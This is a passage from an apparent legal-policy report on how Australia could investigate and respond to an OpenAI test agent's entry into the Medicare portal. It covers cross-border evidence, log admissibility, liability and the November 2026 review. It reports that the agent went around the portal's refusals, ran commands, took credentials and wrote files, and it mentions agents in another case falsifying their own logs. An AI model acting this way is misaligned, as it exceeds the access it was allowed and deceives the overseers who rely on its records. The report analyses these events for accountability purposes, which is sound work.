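The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001. Australia, Canada and the United States are all parties. It covers the collection of electronic evidence for any criminal offence, so the two-year maximum sentence for unauthorised access does not prevent its use. Three of its tools are relevant to the Medicare log.

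Under Article 29, Australia can ask the United States to preserve stored computer data quickly while Australia prepares a full request. The data must be preserved for at least 60 days and, once the full request arrives, until the United States decides on it. The United States may refuse to preserve the data on a few grounds, such as harm to its sovereignty or security. For this kind of offence, it may not require that the conduct also be a crime under its own law before it preserves the data. The convention defines "computer data" to include programs, so a request could cover the model itself as well as the log, in case somebody wants to rerun the test.

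American preservation law is narrower than the convention. The usual statute requires communications and cloud providers to keep records for 90 days, renewable once, if a government body asks. It was designed for customer accounts, so a developer's own logs fall outside it, as they do under the data-access agreement. The Justice Department could still send OpenAI a letter asking it to keep the logs and, if the company hesitated, seek a subpoena. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime, so the company would be foolish to delete anything after receiving such a letter.

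The request would go through the network that Article 35 requires, in which each party names a contact available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The AFP runs Australia's contact point, and the Justice Department's computer crime section runs the American one. If Services Australia had called the AFP when it read the email on the afternoon of 11 September, a preservation request could have reached Washington that day. But the network deals with criminal matters, and a cybersecurity team that thinks it has a routine tip about a weakness has no reason to use it.

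Article 32 lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government if the data is publicly available or if the person with lawful authority to disclose it consents voluntarily. If OpenAI consented, AFP officers in Canberra could open the log on a Californian server without a request to Washington, and there would be no doubt about whether they were infringing American sovereignty. The consent would have to come from someone entitled to give it for the company, which a salesperson in Sydney would not be. If OpenAI refused, Article 32 would give the AFP no additional power.

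The convention's Second Additional Protocol would speed up some of this. It provides for direct requests to providers for subscriber information, faster help in emergencies, and joint investigation teams in which officers from several countries share evidence as they gather it. The direct requests would leave the same gap as the data-access agreement, because they concern service providers and their subscribers. A joint team would suit the Medicare case better, because it could include both the people investigating the developer's records and those investigating the portal. The protocol opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to take effect. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023, but it was not in force at the end of 2025. The United States and Canada have signed it, but Australia was not among the first signatories.

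The United Nations cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, provides for data preservation, mutual assistance and another network of round-the-clock contacts. It covers the offences it lists, including unauthorised access, and others that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Australia signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States and Canada did not sign there. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Even then, it would not help Australia obtain American records unless the United States joined.

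| Route | Who asks | Who decides | Threshold | Time | Result for the Medicare log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Any agency | OpenAI | None | Days to weeks | Summaries published; no public sign of the log |
| Powers over the Sydney office | AFP or the review board | Magistrate, or the board's chair | A suspected offence, or a qualifying incident | Probably weeks | Only what local staff hold, unless the parent company cooperates |
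| Parliamentary summons | Committee | Committee | Relevance to the inquiry | Under two weeks to a hearing | Testimony; no force in California |
| Police-to-police help | AFP | FBI | None in law; in practice an investigation | Days to weeks | Not tried, as far as is known |
| Mutual legal assistance | Attorney-General | US Justice Department, then a judge | A criminal matter | Ten months on average (2013); up to 24 | The log and staff messages, by court order |
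| Data-access order | AFP or NSW police | Australian judge or authorised official | Offence of three years or more, no American target, customer data | No published figure | Not available |
| Budapest preservation request | AFP contact point | US contact point | Any criminal offence | Days | The log kept, but not handed over |

If Australia wanted to prosecute, it could sensibly send a preservation request at once, then accept whatever records OpenAI gives voluntarily, and then file a mutual assistance request for the rest, especially any records OpenAI had declined to share.

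### What makes a log usable as evidence

To use a log as proof of what the agent did, Australian prosecutors would need a court to admit it as evidence. The federal Evidence Act 1995 lets courts accept business records as an exception to the rule against hearsay, which normally requires witnesses to testify in person. The exception doesn't normally cover records prepared for a legal case or in connection with a criminal investigation. The log that OpenAI's systems wrote automatically in June should qualify. The analysis its staff wrote in August and September, perhaps with lawyers involved, might not, so an investigator should ask for the original log.

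The hearsay rule concerns statements made by a person, and the agent's reasoning text was produced by a language model. A court might instead treat the text as the output of a machine, like a reading from a breath-testing device, and ask whether the machine normally produces the output it is supposed to. Records of commands and network traffic can reasonably be expected to meet that test. Reasoning text is a less reliable record of why the model acted, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's own experiments have shown, and a judge might admit it but give it little weight.

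Investigators will need to establish four things about the log.

*Preservation.* OpenAI should keep the raw log, the instructions, the tool settings, the portal's replies and the model file as they were on 19 June. No public document gives OpenAI's retention period for such records. They survived at least until the review in August, but without a legal hold nothing obliges the company to keep them until an Australian court case.

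Services Australia could check whether OpenAI's log is complete by comparing it with its own server log, if it still has logs from June. METR and Redwood Research had no separate record of this kind. Each request in OpenAI's log should match one in the server log at the same time. A request that appears only in the server log would suggest that part of OpenAI's log is missing or that another agent made the request. Where agents used other companies' browsing services, those companies may hold a third record.

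Investigators need proof that nobody has altered the log. They usually rely on a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. If OpenAI had computed a hash when it found the run in August and given it to Australia in the September email, anyone could later check that the file hadn't changed since then. A hash can't reveal changes made before it was computed or show that the log was accurate in the first place, and agents in the Hugging Face case falsified some of their logs. A stronger safeguard is a recorder that the agent can't reach, with the hash computed as the run proceeds. ISO/IEC 27037, the international standard for handling digital evidence, asks investigators to document every person who handles a file and every step they take, but it dates from 2012, before anyone had to worry about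 agents editing their own logs.

Under the data-access agreement, Australian authorities can require a company to certify that its records are authentic, or that no such records exist. A mutual assistance request can seek similar certificates, and the Foreign Evidence Act 1994 sets separate rules for admitting records obtained that way. If OpenAI hands over records voluntarily, someone from the company needs to give a statement and perhaps appear in court. OpenAI should agree to this when it hands over the records.

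Model reruns led Anthropic to change its account of its own incidents. To rerun the Medicare agent, investigators would need the same model version, surrounding code and settings, and a working copy of the portal as it stood in June. The agency has since strengthened the portal, so somebody would have to rebuild the old version on an isolated machine.

One rerun would show little, because a model given the same input can produce different output each time. If the agent entered the copied portal in none of 20 reruns, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A few hundred reruns without an entry would lower that limit to around 1%, but would cost much more. Investigators could then change one thing at a time, such as making the portal's refusals clearer or adding an instruction to use only published figures, and see whether the agent still entered the portal.

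A court can order OpenAI to produce existing records, but it is much less clear that a mutual assistance request could make the company run new experiments or give a foreign government an unreleased model. Australia would probably have to settle for observing reruns on OpenAI's premises. A preservation request for the model would at least keep reruns possible.

### Tumbler Ridge, where the records belonged to a user

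On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, most of them at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. The shooter had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI held the records of that use in the United States. Canadian police therefore had much the same problem with records held abroad as Australia did seven months later, though the records were of a different kind.

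OpenAI had known about the account since June 2025, when its systems flagged it for violent content. The Wall Street Journal reported after the shooting that about a dozen employees had discussed the case and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company closed the account but did not contact the police. It later said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It approached the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, about eight months after closing the account. In a letter to the Canadian government later in February, OpenAI said that it had since found a second account and that it would have referred the first one under its revised rules.

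Before the shooting, the RCMP could not have requested the developer's records because it did not know the account existed. An assistance treaty or a faster legal channel between Canada and the United States would have helped only after someone told the police about the account.

After the shooting, police could use Canada's Criminal Code to demand that a company preserve data. They could also ask a judge to order it to produce records, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that an offence had occurred and that the records would provide evidence of it. British Columbia's highest court held in 2018 that a judge could make such an order against Craigslist, an American website with no office in the province, because it did business there online. The same reasoning would probably cover ChatGPT. But a Canadian judge can't enforce the order in California, and the US Stored Communications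 Act may forbid the company to comply. The Act generally bars American providers from disclosing the contents of customers' communications without an American warrant, though there are exceptions, including for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. American courts have not settled how far the Act covers conversations with a chatbot.

Mutual legal assistance was therefore the dependable way to obtain the full conversations. Canada and the United States signed their treaty in 1985, and it took effect in 1990. The procedure resembles the Australian one and ends before an American judge. Canadian police also had practical advantages over Australian investigators. OpenAI had contacted them, and because the suspect was dead, nobody was likely to contest the evidence at a trial.

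A data-access agreement like Australia's would have suited the Tumbler Ridge records. The account holder lived in Canada and was not, so far as is known, an American. Murder carries a penalty far above any three-year threshold, and the conversations were data that a public service stored for a user, which is what such agreements are meant to cover. But Canada had no such agreement, and Australia's could not be used to obtain the Medicare log.

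Canada and the United States announced in March 2022 that they were negotiating such an agreement, but they had not announced a result by early 2026. Canadian law would have to change first. The government put some of the necessary powers into Bill C-2, a border security bill it introduced in June 2025. One would let police ask foreign providers for subscriber information with a judge's approval. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab oppose an agreement because American police would in return be able to send orders directly to companies in Canada, without a Canadian judge checking that the orders respect Canadian privacy rights. That is a serious drawback, and Tumbler Ridge is weak evidence for accepting it, since the worst delay in that case came before any police force was involved.

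Australia and Canada have their own assistance treaty, signed in 1989 and in force since 1990. It would be the formal route for obtaining records if a Canadian developer's agent entered an Australian system, or the reverse. Under the treaty, a Canadian judge could order a Canadian developer to hand over its log, which is not possible under the March 2026 memorandum between the two countries' industry departments.

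The Australia–Canada agreement does not help either country obtain records held in the United States. Under Article 5 of the Australia–US data-access agreement, Australia may not issue an order at the request of a third government or to obtain information for one. Under Article 9, it may not pass on the data it obtains without American consent, unless the data is already public. Canadian police therefore could not have asked the AFP to obtain the Tumbler Ridge conversations for them.

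## Who can be held liable, and where a penalty can be enforced

Even with the complete log of the Medicare run, an Australian prosecutor would need an offence that fits what the agent did and a defendant whom an Australian court could punish. In September, Albanese said, "There will obviously be legal consequences on it," according to Information Age. By November, HeadTopics was reporting that OpenAI would probably face no legal consequences.

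### The offence that fits best

Section 478.1 of Australia's federal Criminal Code covers unauthorised access to restricted data. The Australian Government's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026), the version in force on the day of the Medicare entry, lists it among the "other computer offences", after the serious ones. The prosecution must prove that a person caused unauthorised access to the data or modified it, intended to do so, and knew that the access was unauthorised. The Council of Europe's *Cybercrime legislation*, a 2020 profile of Australian law, prints an older text that also requires the data to be on a Commonwealth computer or held for the Commonwealth, or the access to take place through a telecommunications service. The entry would have met this requirement too.

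Data is "restricted" if an access control system on the computer limits who can reach it. Access is unauthorised if the person who causes it is not entitled to, and a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it.

| What the prosecution must prove | What the known facts suggest |
|---|---|
| The data was restricted | Likely for credentials and internal files; doubtful for statistics that any guest could look up |
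| The access was unauthorised | Likely: the portal refused some requests, and OpenAI concedes the model gained non-public access |
| A person caused it | Arguable: staff set the task and gave the model a live internet connection |
| That person intended it | Unlikely: staff expected an answer from published statistics |
| That person knew it was unauthorised | Unlikely: OpenAI's first known record of the entry dates from August |

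The Code's computer offences apply to conduct abroad when a result of it occurs in Australia. The Code also treats a message sent over the internet from California to an Australian server as conduct partly in Australia. In the Children's Court of Victoria's *CDPP v TK* (2018), the defendant pleaded guilty to this offence and a more serious one after entering a large American corporation's network. Knowledge is hard to deny when a person breaks into a network by hand.

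Nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen the Medicare agent's act. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *'Fault Elements' for Criminal Code Act 1995 Offences* explains that knowledge is the same kind of awareness about a circumstance. An engineer who suspects that a model might occasionally misbehave does not have that awareness. What OpenAI learned in August can't count as its state of mind for an act in June, though the delay would be relevant to how a court viewed the company.

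The agent log might make the offence look easier to prove than it is, because only a person can commit it and the law does not treat an AI model as a person. Reasoning text in which the model notes that the portal has refused it and plans a way round would be close to a confession if a human defendant had written it.

The more serious offence in section 477.2 covers unauthorised modification of data and carries up to ten years in prison. The agent wrote files to the server, and adding data counts as modification. The prosecution would have to show that the defendant was reckless about impairing the data or access to it, but not that anything stopped working. It would also have to prove that the defendant knew the modification was unauthorised, so this charge fails for the same reason.

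### How a company can be guilty

A company can commit any offence in the Code, including one that carries imprisonment, for which the court imposes a fine instead. The University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons* reproduces the general rule from section 12.1. Under the sections that follow, the court attributes the physical act to the company if an employee, agent or officer did it within the scope of their job or authority. "Agent" here means someone with legal authority to act for the company, such as a sales representative, and a court would probably not extend the word to software.

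The prosecution could avoid that problem by treating the launch of the test as the physical act, since an employee did that. It would then need to attribute intention and knowledge to OpenAI in one of these ways:

- The board intentionally or knowingly carried out the conduct, or authorised or permitted the offence.
- A "high managerial agent", meaning someone senior enough for their conduct to represent company policy, did so. The company escapes if it proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent the conduct.
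- The company had a corporate culture that encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance.

No public evidence connects a director or senior manager with the entry. Jason Kwon told the October hearing that Sam Altman did not know of the breach when he met Marles on 1 September, although others in the company did, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Under the Code, proof that the board or a manager was reckless cannot substitute for proof of intention or knowledge.

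Corporate culture is the remaining argument for a prosecution, and the best one. Prosecutors could try to show that OpenAI habitually ran powerful models with live internet access and paid little attention to where they went. But much of the known evidence postdates the entry, including the alert of 27 June and the decision to resume cybersecurity evaluations in July. Prosecutors would look for evidence in the staff messages. Australian courts have seldom considered the culture provisions and are not known to have applied them to an act that no employee chose.

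A conviction would also bring only a small fine. Federal law converts the offence's two-year maximum sentence into a maximum fine of 120 penalty units for a person and five times that for a company. At the June 2026 value of $330 a unit, a company could be fined at most $198,000 per offence, which is less than OpenAI was spending each day in October to search its old logs.

### The argument over prosecution

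Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and that OpenAI's officers should answer for the breach. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," he said in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Walsh, whose university has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI, argued that the company could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the machine from the internet. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, said that leaving the hack unchallenged would set a poor precedent. She found OpenAI's word for such behaviour, "misaligned", a little disingenuous because developers build these models to overcome obstacles.

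Lawyers were more doubtful. Blaine Hattie, of the firm Sutton Laurence King, named section 478.1 as the relevant offence but called AI agents "a poor fit" for it. He said an agent has no legal personality, so the prosecutor must prove the state of mind of whoever deployed it, which is very difficult when the agent does something its operator did not direct or foresee. Sparke Helmore, another Australian law firm, reached a similar view based on the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases and also expected trouble collecting evidence across borders.

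Walsh's argument is mostly about carelessness, and he is persuasive on that point, but section 478.1 does not include negligence as a fault element. His comparison with human hackers holds only if someone at OpenAI had the same state of mind as a hacker. Hattie said he could not determine whether OpenAI had committed an offence.

No Australian authority has publicly decided the question either. The Federal Police had not investigated, for the procedural reason that nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' statement that the agent acted "without breaking any current law" therefore goes beyond anything the police are known to have found. No time limit applies to offences of this seriousness, so the police could still investigate. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, appeared to accept that the existing law has a gap when he said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did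 not know the computer was loaded". The government proposes to close it with an offence of failing to prevent AI misconduct, which would not apply to the June entry.

### Prosecution in Canada or the United States

Canadian prosecutors would have much the same difficulty. Section 342.1 of Canada's Criminal Code makes it an offence to obtain a computer service "fraudulently and without colour of right", roughly meaning dishonestly and without an honest belief that one is entitled to it. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. A separate offence covers wilful interference with computer data. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's 1985 decision in *Libman*, Canadian courts can try a case that has a "real and substantial link" to Canada, which an intrusion into a Canadian server would have.

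For a company to commit such an offence in Canada, a senior officer must take part in it, direct others to do it, or fail to take all reasonable measures to stop it after learning that a representative is committing it. The last condition could matter in a future case, because a manager who learned that an agent was inside a foreign server and let the run continue would be in a far worse position than one who read about it weeks later. The prosecution would still have to persuade a court that a person, not only a model, was committing the offence.

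The home country has its own offence and much better access to the evidence. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information. Since 2001 it has expressly covered computers outside the United States whose use affects American commerce or communications, so an American prosecutor could probably bring a case about an Australian government server. A federal grand jury could demand the log without using a treaty.

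American companies are also easier to convict. A company is usually criminally liable for an employee's crime, however junior the employee, if the employee acted within the scope of the job and partly for the company's benefit. But an employee must still have intended the unauthorised access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in the *hiQ* case in 2022 that collecting data from a website open to everyone is probably not access without authorisation. OpenAI could use that decision to defend the agent's statistics queries, but it wouldn't help much with the commands the agent ran or the credentials it took.

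No American charge over the Medicare or Hugging Face entries is publicly known. Australia could ask the Justice Department to consider a charge but could not compel it to bring one.

### Suing the developer

A civil claim avoids some of these problems, because many claims require only negligence and the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. The Commonwealth of Australia, which Services Australia is part of, would be the likely claimant in the Medicare case.

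The rules of Australia's superior courts allow a claimant who has suffered damage in Australia to serve a claim on a foreign company. OpenAI could ask the court to halt the proceedings, but under the High Court's 1990 decision in *Voth v Manildra Flour Mills* it would have to show that Australia was a "clearly inappropriate" place to hear the case. Under the Supreme Court's 2012 *Van Breda* decision, a Canadian court looks for a connection to the province, such as a wrong committed there or a defendant doing business there. It can still decline a case if another country's courts are clearly more appropriate.

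**Which law applies.** In both countries the court applies the law of the place where the wrong happened. For an intrusion, that could be the country where the server was, or California, where staff designed the test and connected it to the internet. *Voth* helps OpenAI. In that case an accountant in Missouri gave careless advice that cost an Australian business money, and the High Court held that the wrong happened in Missouri because he did the work there. Services Australia would rather rely on *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), in which the same court held that an article on an American server had defamed a Melbourne businessman in Victoria, where people read it. An agent that sends commands to a machine in Australia and takes files from it seems closer to *Gutnick*, but no Australian court has decided the point.

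The claimant's main difficulty is that the agent damaged nothing. Services Australia's losses are staff time, forensic work and strengthening the portal, and there is no public figure for them. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, because it does not follow from injury or damaged property. Australian courts allow recovery for it only in limited circumstances. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), potato growers recovered the income they lost when a company introduced a plant disease on a neighbouring farm, partly because the company could have identified the growers at risk and the growers couldn't protect themselves. OpenAI would argue that it owed no duty to any particular party, because a developer that sends an agent onto the open internet cannot list who might be harmed. It would also argue that the portal was badly protected and needed repair anyway.

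People whose information an agent takes have another claim. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy without proving loss, but they must show the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. Sparke Helmore thinks an individual might be unable to get evidence of recklessness, because the developer holds it. Ontario's courts recognise a similar wrong, but in 2022 they refused to extend it to Equifax, a credit agency whose files hackers had stolen, because Equifax had not itself intruded. A developer whose own agent entered the files would find that defence harder to use. In the Medicare case, neither claim seems available, because OpenAI and the government both say the agent took no personal information.

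No treaty obliges an American court to enforce an Australian judgment against OpenAI, but California courts normally recognise foreign money judgments under a state statute. Exceptions include cases where the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant or the judgment offends California's public policy. OpenAI's Sydney office would support jurisdiction only if the claim arose from business done through that office, and a claim over a test conducted from California would not. If OpenAI defended the case on its merits in Australia, it would normally lose the right to object to jurisdiction. If it stayed away, the claimant might win by default and then have trouble collecting.

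Australia could avoid the enforcement problem by suing in California. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a victim, including a government body, to claim compensation if its losses in a year reach $5,000. Those losses include the cost of responding to an intrusion and assessing the damage, so the Act fits Services Australia's expenses far better than negligence law does. The claimant has two years from the act or from the discovery of the damage, so until at least June 2028, and must prove that somebody accessed the computer intentionally. A negligence claim under California law would not require proof of intention, but in 2019 the state's highest court ruled that local businesses could not recover purely economic losses from a gas leak near Los Angeles.

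### Fines and the penal-judgment rule

A regulator's fine is harder to collect abroad than damages, because courts do not enforce another country's penal laws. The leading cases arose from one dispute in the 1890s. Huntington, a creditor of a New York company, won a judgment there against one of its directors, Attrill, who had signed a false statement about its finances. When Huntington tried to collect in Maryland and Ontario, Attrill argued that the New York law was penal. The US Supreme Court and the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Canada, both rejected that argument. They asked whether the law aimed to punish an offence against the public or to give a private person a remedy, and Huntington was collecting a debt owed to himself.

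California's statute on foreign judgments follows the same division and excludes fines and other penalties. The foreign court's name for a payment does not decide whether it is a penalty. In *de Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), the Ninth Circuit considered a French award of €2 million against an American art publisher who had breached a court order. French courts use such awards to pressure people who disobey them, but the Ninth Circuit held that this one was not a penalty under the statute because the money went to the copyright owner, not the state.

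If a future Australian regulator fined OpenAI for a badly run test, an American court would almost certainly refuse to collect the fine, but it could enforce an Australian court's order that OpenAI pay Services Australia's repair costs. A legislature that wants money from a developer with few local assets therefore has reason to provide for compensation as well as fines. An Australian court likewise would not collect an American regulator's fine.

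In June 2026, no Australian regulator had an obvious power to fine OpenAI for the Medicare entry. The privacy commissioner's powers apply only where personal information is involved, as it was in the action against the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI.

### An order that stopped at the border

A 2024 case tested how far an Australian court would go against an American company. On 15 April that year, a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service at a Sydney church. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates harmful material online, ordered the social media company X to remove 65 posts showing the attack. X hid them from users in Australia, but people there could still see them by using a VPN to disguise their location. The commissioner argued that the Online Safety Act therefore required X to hide the posts from everyone in the world.

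The Federal Court granted a temporary worldwide order on 22 April, but on 13 May Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend it. The Act required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material, and he did not think Parliament meant this to include deciding what people in other countries may see. He gave weight to expert evidence that an American court would be very unlikely to enforce such an order because the US Constitution protects speech. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

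A court order that applies abroad may have little effect if foreign courts won't enforce it. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Later that year, a federal judge in California ruled that the order was unenforceable in the United States.

An order about an AI agent might fare better. An Australian court could direct OpenAI to keep its agents out of Australian government systems, or to preserve the log of a run. Either order would require OpenAI to act in California but would not restrict what people elsewhere may read, which was the main objection in both cases. American courts could still decline to enforce the order, since California's statute covers only judgments for sums of money. In Australia, the usual punishment for disobeying it would be a fine or the seizure of local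 property.

### Leverage inside the country

A government can collect a penalty from whatever the developer owns on its territory. For OpenAI in Australia, this may be little more than the assets of its local office. If a local subsidiary holds the lease and the bank account, a fine against the American parent does not automatically apply to those assets, although a court could seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary. The government may also be able to collect from Australian customers' payments.

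Permission to do business in Australia is worth more to OpenAI and Anthropic than the assets they hold there. Each company had agreed to be the main buyer of computing power from large data centres planned in the country, and both projects were awaiting government clearance in October, The Straits Times reported. Policy experts told TimesLIVE that the breach could count against the companies when planning authorities consider whether a project has a "social licence", meaning that it benefits the surrounding community. Greens senator Mehreen Faruqi wanted data-centre construction halted until Australia had regulated AI.

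Refusing planning permission would be an awkward punishment, though. An official who refuses a data centre must normally rely on the grounds in the planning law, such as land, power and water, and a court could overturn a refusal that was really a penalty for an intrusion. The refusal would also hurt the Australian developer building the centre. A licence with conditions about the tenant's conduct would provide a clearer legal basis. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the parliamentary committee that questioned Kwon recommended licences for AI infrastructure in its final report, but left open who would need one, who would issue it and how it would fit with planning approval. The committee's recommendations do not change the law.

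Excluding a developer from the Australian market would be the strongest measure but the least likely, since Australian businesses and agencies depend on these products. The American government might also retaliate. Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 and its levies on platforms that carry news have already angered the Trump administration. Henry Fraser, who researches technology law at Queensland University of Technology, thought the Australian government either did not expect an American backlash or had decided that domestic concern about AI mattered more.

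### When a government is responsible

Australia could not hold the United States responsible for OpenAI's Medicare run as its own act, because no evidence suggests that any part of the American government directed it. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility are widely accepted as a statement of customary law. Under them, a state is responsible for its own organs, for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private conduct that it later adopts as its own. It is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because the company is based there and follows its laws.

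The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so its staff's conduct in the July tests counts as Britain's. A state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their instructions, and it would be odd if Britain could avoid responsibility because an AI agent had chosen how to pursue the goal its institute set. It is much less clear whether the 19 actions against real people and organisations violated another country's rights, since the institute found no damage.

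A government can also breach international law by failing to restrain private conduct. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships that had struck mines in its waters. Britain had not proved who laid the mines, but the court found that Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. It held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. A state can meet this duty of *due diligence* by making reasonable efforts, even if they fail. It breaches the duty if it knows, or should know, of the danger and has the means to reduce it, but does too little.

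This gives Australia a weak claim over the June 2026 entry. Nothing public suggests that American officials knew of it before September, and OpenAI itself hadn't noticed. But after the Hugging Face disclosure in July, it became harder for a government to claim it didn't know that agents under test may enter other people's systems. A government that knew this and did nothing would be in a weaker legal position if an agent later disabled a foreign hospital.

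### What the Trail Smelter tribunal decided

The best-known precedent for cross-border damage by a private company is the case of a smelter at Trail, British Columbia. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada paid $350,000 for damage up to 1932, and Canada and the United States agreed by treaty in 1935 to put the remaining questions to a tribunal.

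In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States a further $78,000, mainly for damage to land. In 1941 it held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, set limits on the smelter's operation and required instruments to record the fumes. It found that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing.

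The tribunal also refused one claim that resembles Australia's. The United States sought compensation for the violation of its sovereignty, measured by what it had spent investigating the fumes. The tribunal awarded nothing because it did not read the treaty as covering such costs. Nearly all the known loss in the Medicare case consists of similar costs.

Lawyers disagree about whether the principle applies to computer intrusions. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study of international law in cyberspace, concludes that states must exercise due diligence over cyber operations from their territory that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for that state. France, Germany and the Netherlands are among the governments that accept such a duty. Australia's published position is more cautious, holding that a state should take reasonable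 steps to stop an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows of the act and is able to stop it.

Britain, New Zealand and Israel have all questioned whether state practice yet supports a binding duty to prevent cross-border cyber harm, and the United States, the home country in every case here, has not endorsed one. In 2015 a UN group of government experts listed the duty only as a voluntary norm. The International Law Commission's articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities with physical consequences. Eric Talbot Jensen and Sean Watts, two American law professors, warned in 2017 that a firm duty could make conflict more likely, because a state that suffered an intrusion could treat the other state's inaction as a breach and retaliate.

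The differences between Trail Smelter and the Medicare entry favour the doubters. The smelter polluted the same valley for years, and Canada knew about it. The agent entered the portal once, unnoticed, and Albanese himself called the damage minor. The comparison would be more useful if a developer's agents kept entering foreign systems after repeated complaints. Even then, the affected country would need a court or tribunal able to hear the case. Canada had agreed to the 1935 tribunal, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

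A later case over the smelter did not involve the governments. In 2004 two members of the Colville tribes in Washington State sued its owner, Teck, in an American federal court over waste it had dumped in the river, and the tribes joined the case. American law on hazardous waste makes polluters pay the cost of investigating and responding to contamination, even if they did not intend it. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit upheld an award of more than $8 million to the tribes for these costs. The tribunal had refused to compensate the United States for the same kind of expense in 1938.

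## Australia's rapid review and the duty to report incidents, November 2026

No Australian law in force in June 2026 required OpenAI to tell anyone that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the most serious cyber incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) within 12 hours and others within 72 hours, but that duty falls on the organisation whose systems are affected. The developer of the AI model behind an incident had no equivalent duty.

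On 10 November 2026 the Australian government said it would create a duty to report incidents. The same day, it accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had led after the Medicare incident. It also announced a plan to legislate six duties for the developers of the most advanced AI models, with a new regulator to enforce them. Cabinet had agreed to the plan that morning, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

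Press reports often treated the review and the separate plan as one. Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall* lists the regulator among the review's recommendations, and Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the accepted measures oblige companies to report misaligned behaviour immediately. More careful accounts contradict both claims. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no new duty, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) treats the regulator as part of the separate plan, which came without draft legislation.

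### What the review recommended

Many of the recommendations ask officials only to consider a measure. The government accepted these recommendations, but it could still decide against the measures. The table groups the main recommendations by subject.

| Subject | What the review asks for | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by developers (recommendation 3) | Consider mandatory, time-bound reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents | Legislation |
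| Protection for those who report (recommendation 4) | Explore legal protection for reports of incidents, near misses and weaknesses | Legislation |
| Criminal law | Consider penalties for very serious breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence | Advice from two departments and the Federal Police, then legislation |
| Reporting by government agencies | Clarify when agencies must report a weakness or incident, and to whom | Instructions to agencies |
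| Government computer systems | Train staff in AI, raise minimum defences, connect fewer systems to the internet | Money and work by agencies |
| AI Safety Institute | Consider what capacity it needs for research and for testing models | A budget decision |
| AI developers | Encourage them to do research, training and safety work in Australia | Negotiation |
| National crisis plans | Consider how AI affects the hazards they cover | Findings and proposed changes by the end of 2026 |

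The changes for agencies are modest but could come soonest, because ministers can direct how departments handle email without going through parliament. Services Australia took four days to pass OpenAI's notice to ASD. A clear rule could have required whoever read the mailbox to forward any developer's notice about its own model at once, before anyone had confirmed the weakness.

The government published the recommendations but not the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Nobody outside the government can check his claim against the report, and it seems at odds with both the unnoticed intrusion into the portal and the recommendations to raise minimum defences and take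 systems off the internet.

None of the recommendations that EconoTimes, Piper Alderman and HeadTopics describe covers cooperation between governments or obtaining a developer's records from abroad. Recommendation 3 would reduce the need for help from other governments, because a company that must report an incident has to hand over some facts itself. It would not give investigators the agent log unless the law required companies to provide it.

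### The planned regulator

In July 2026, before anyone in the government knew about the Medicare entry, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, had announced national standards for AI. The November plan would put safety duties into the same legislation. Developers that want to operate in Australia would have to:

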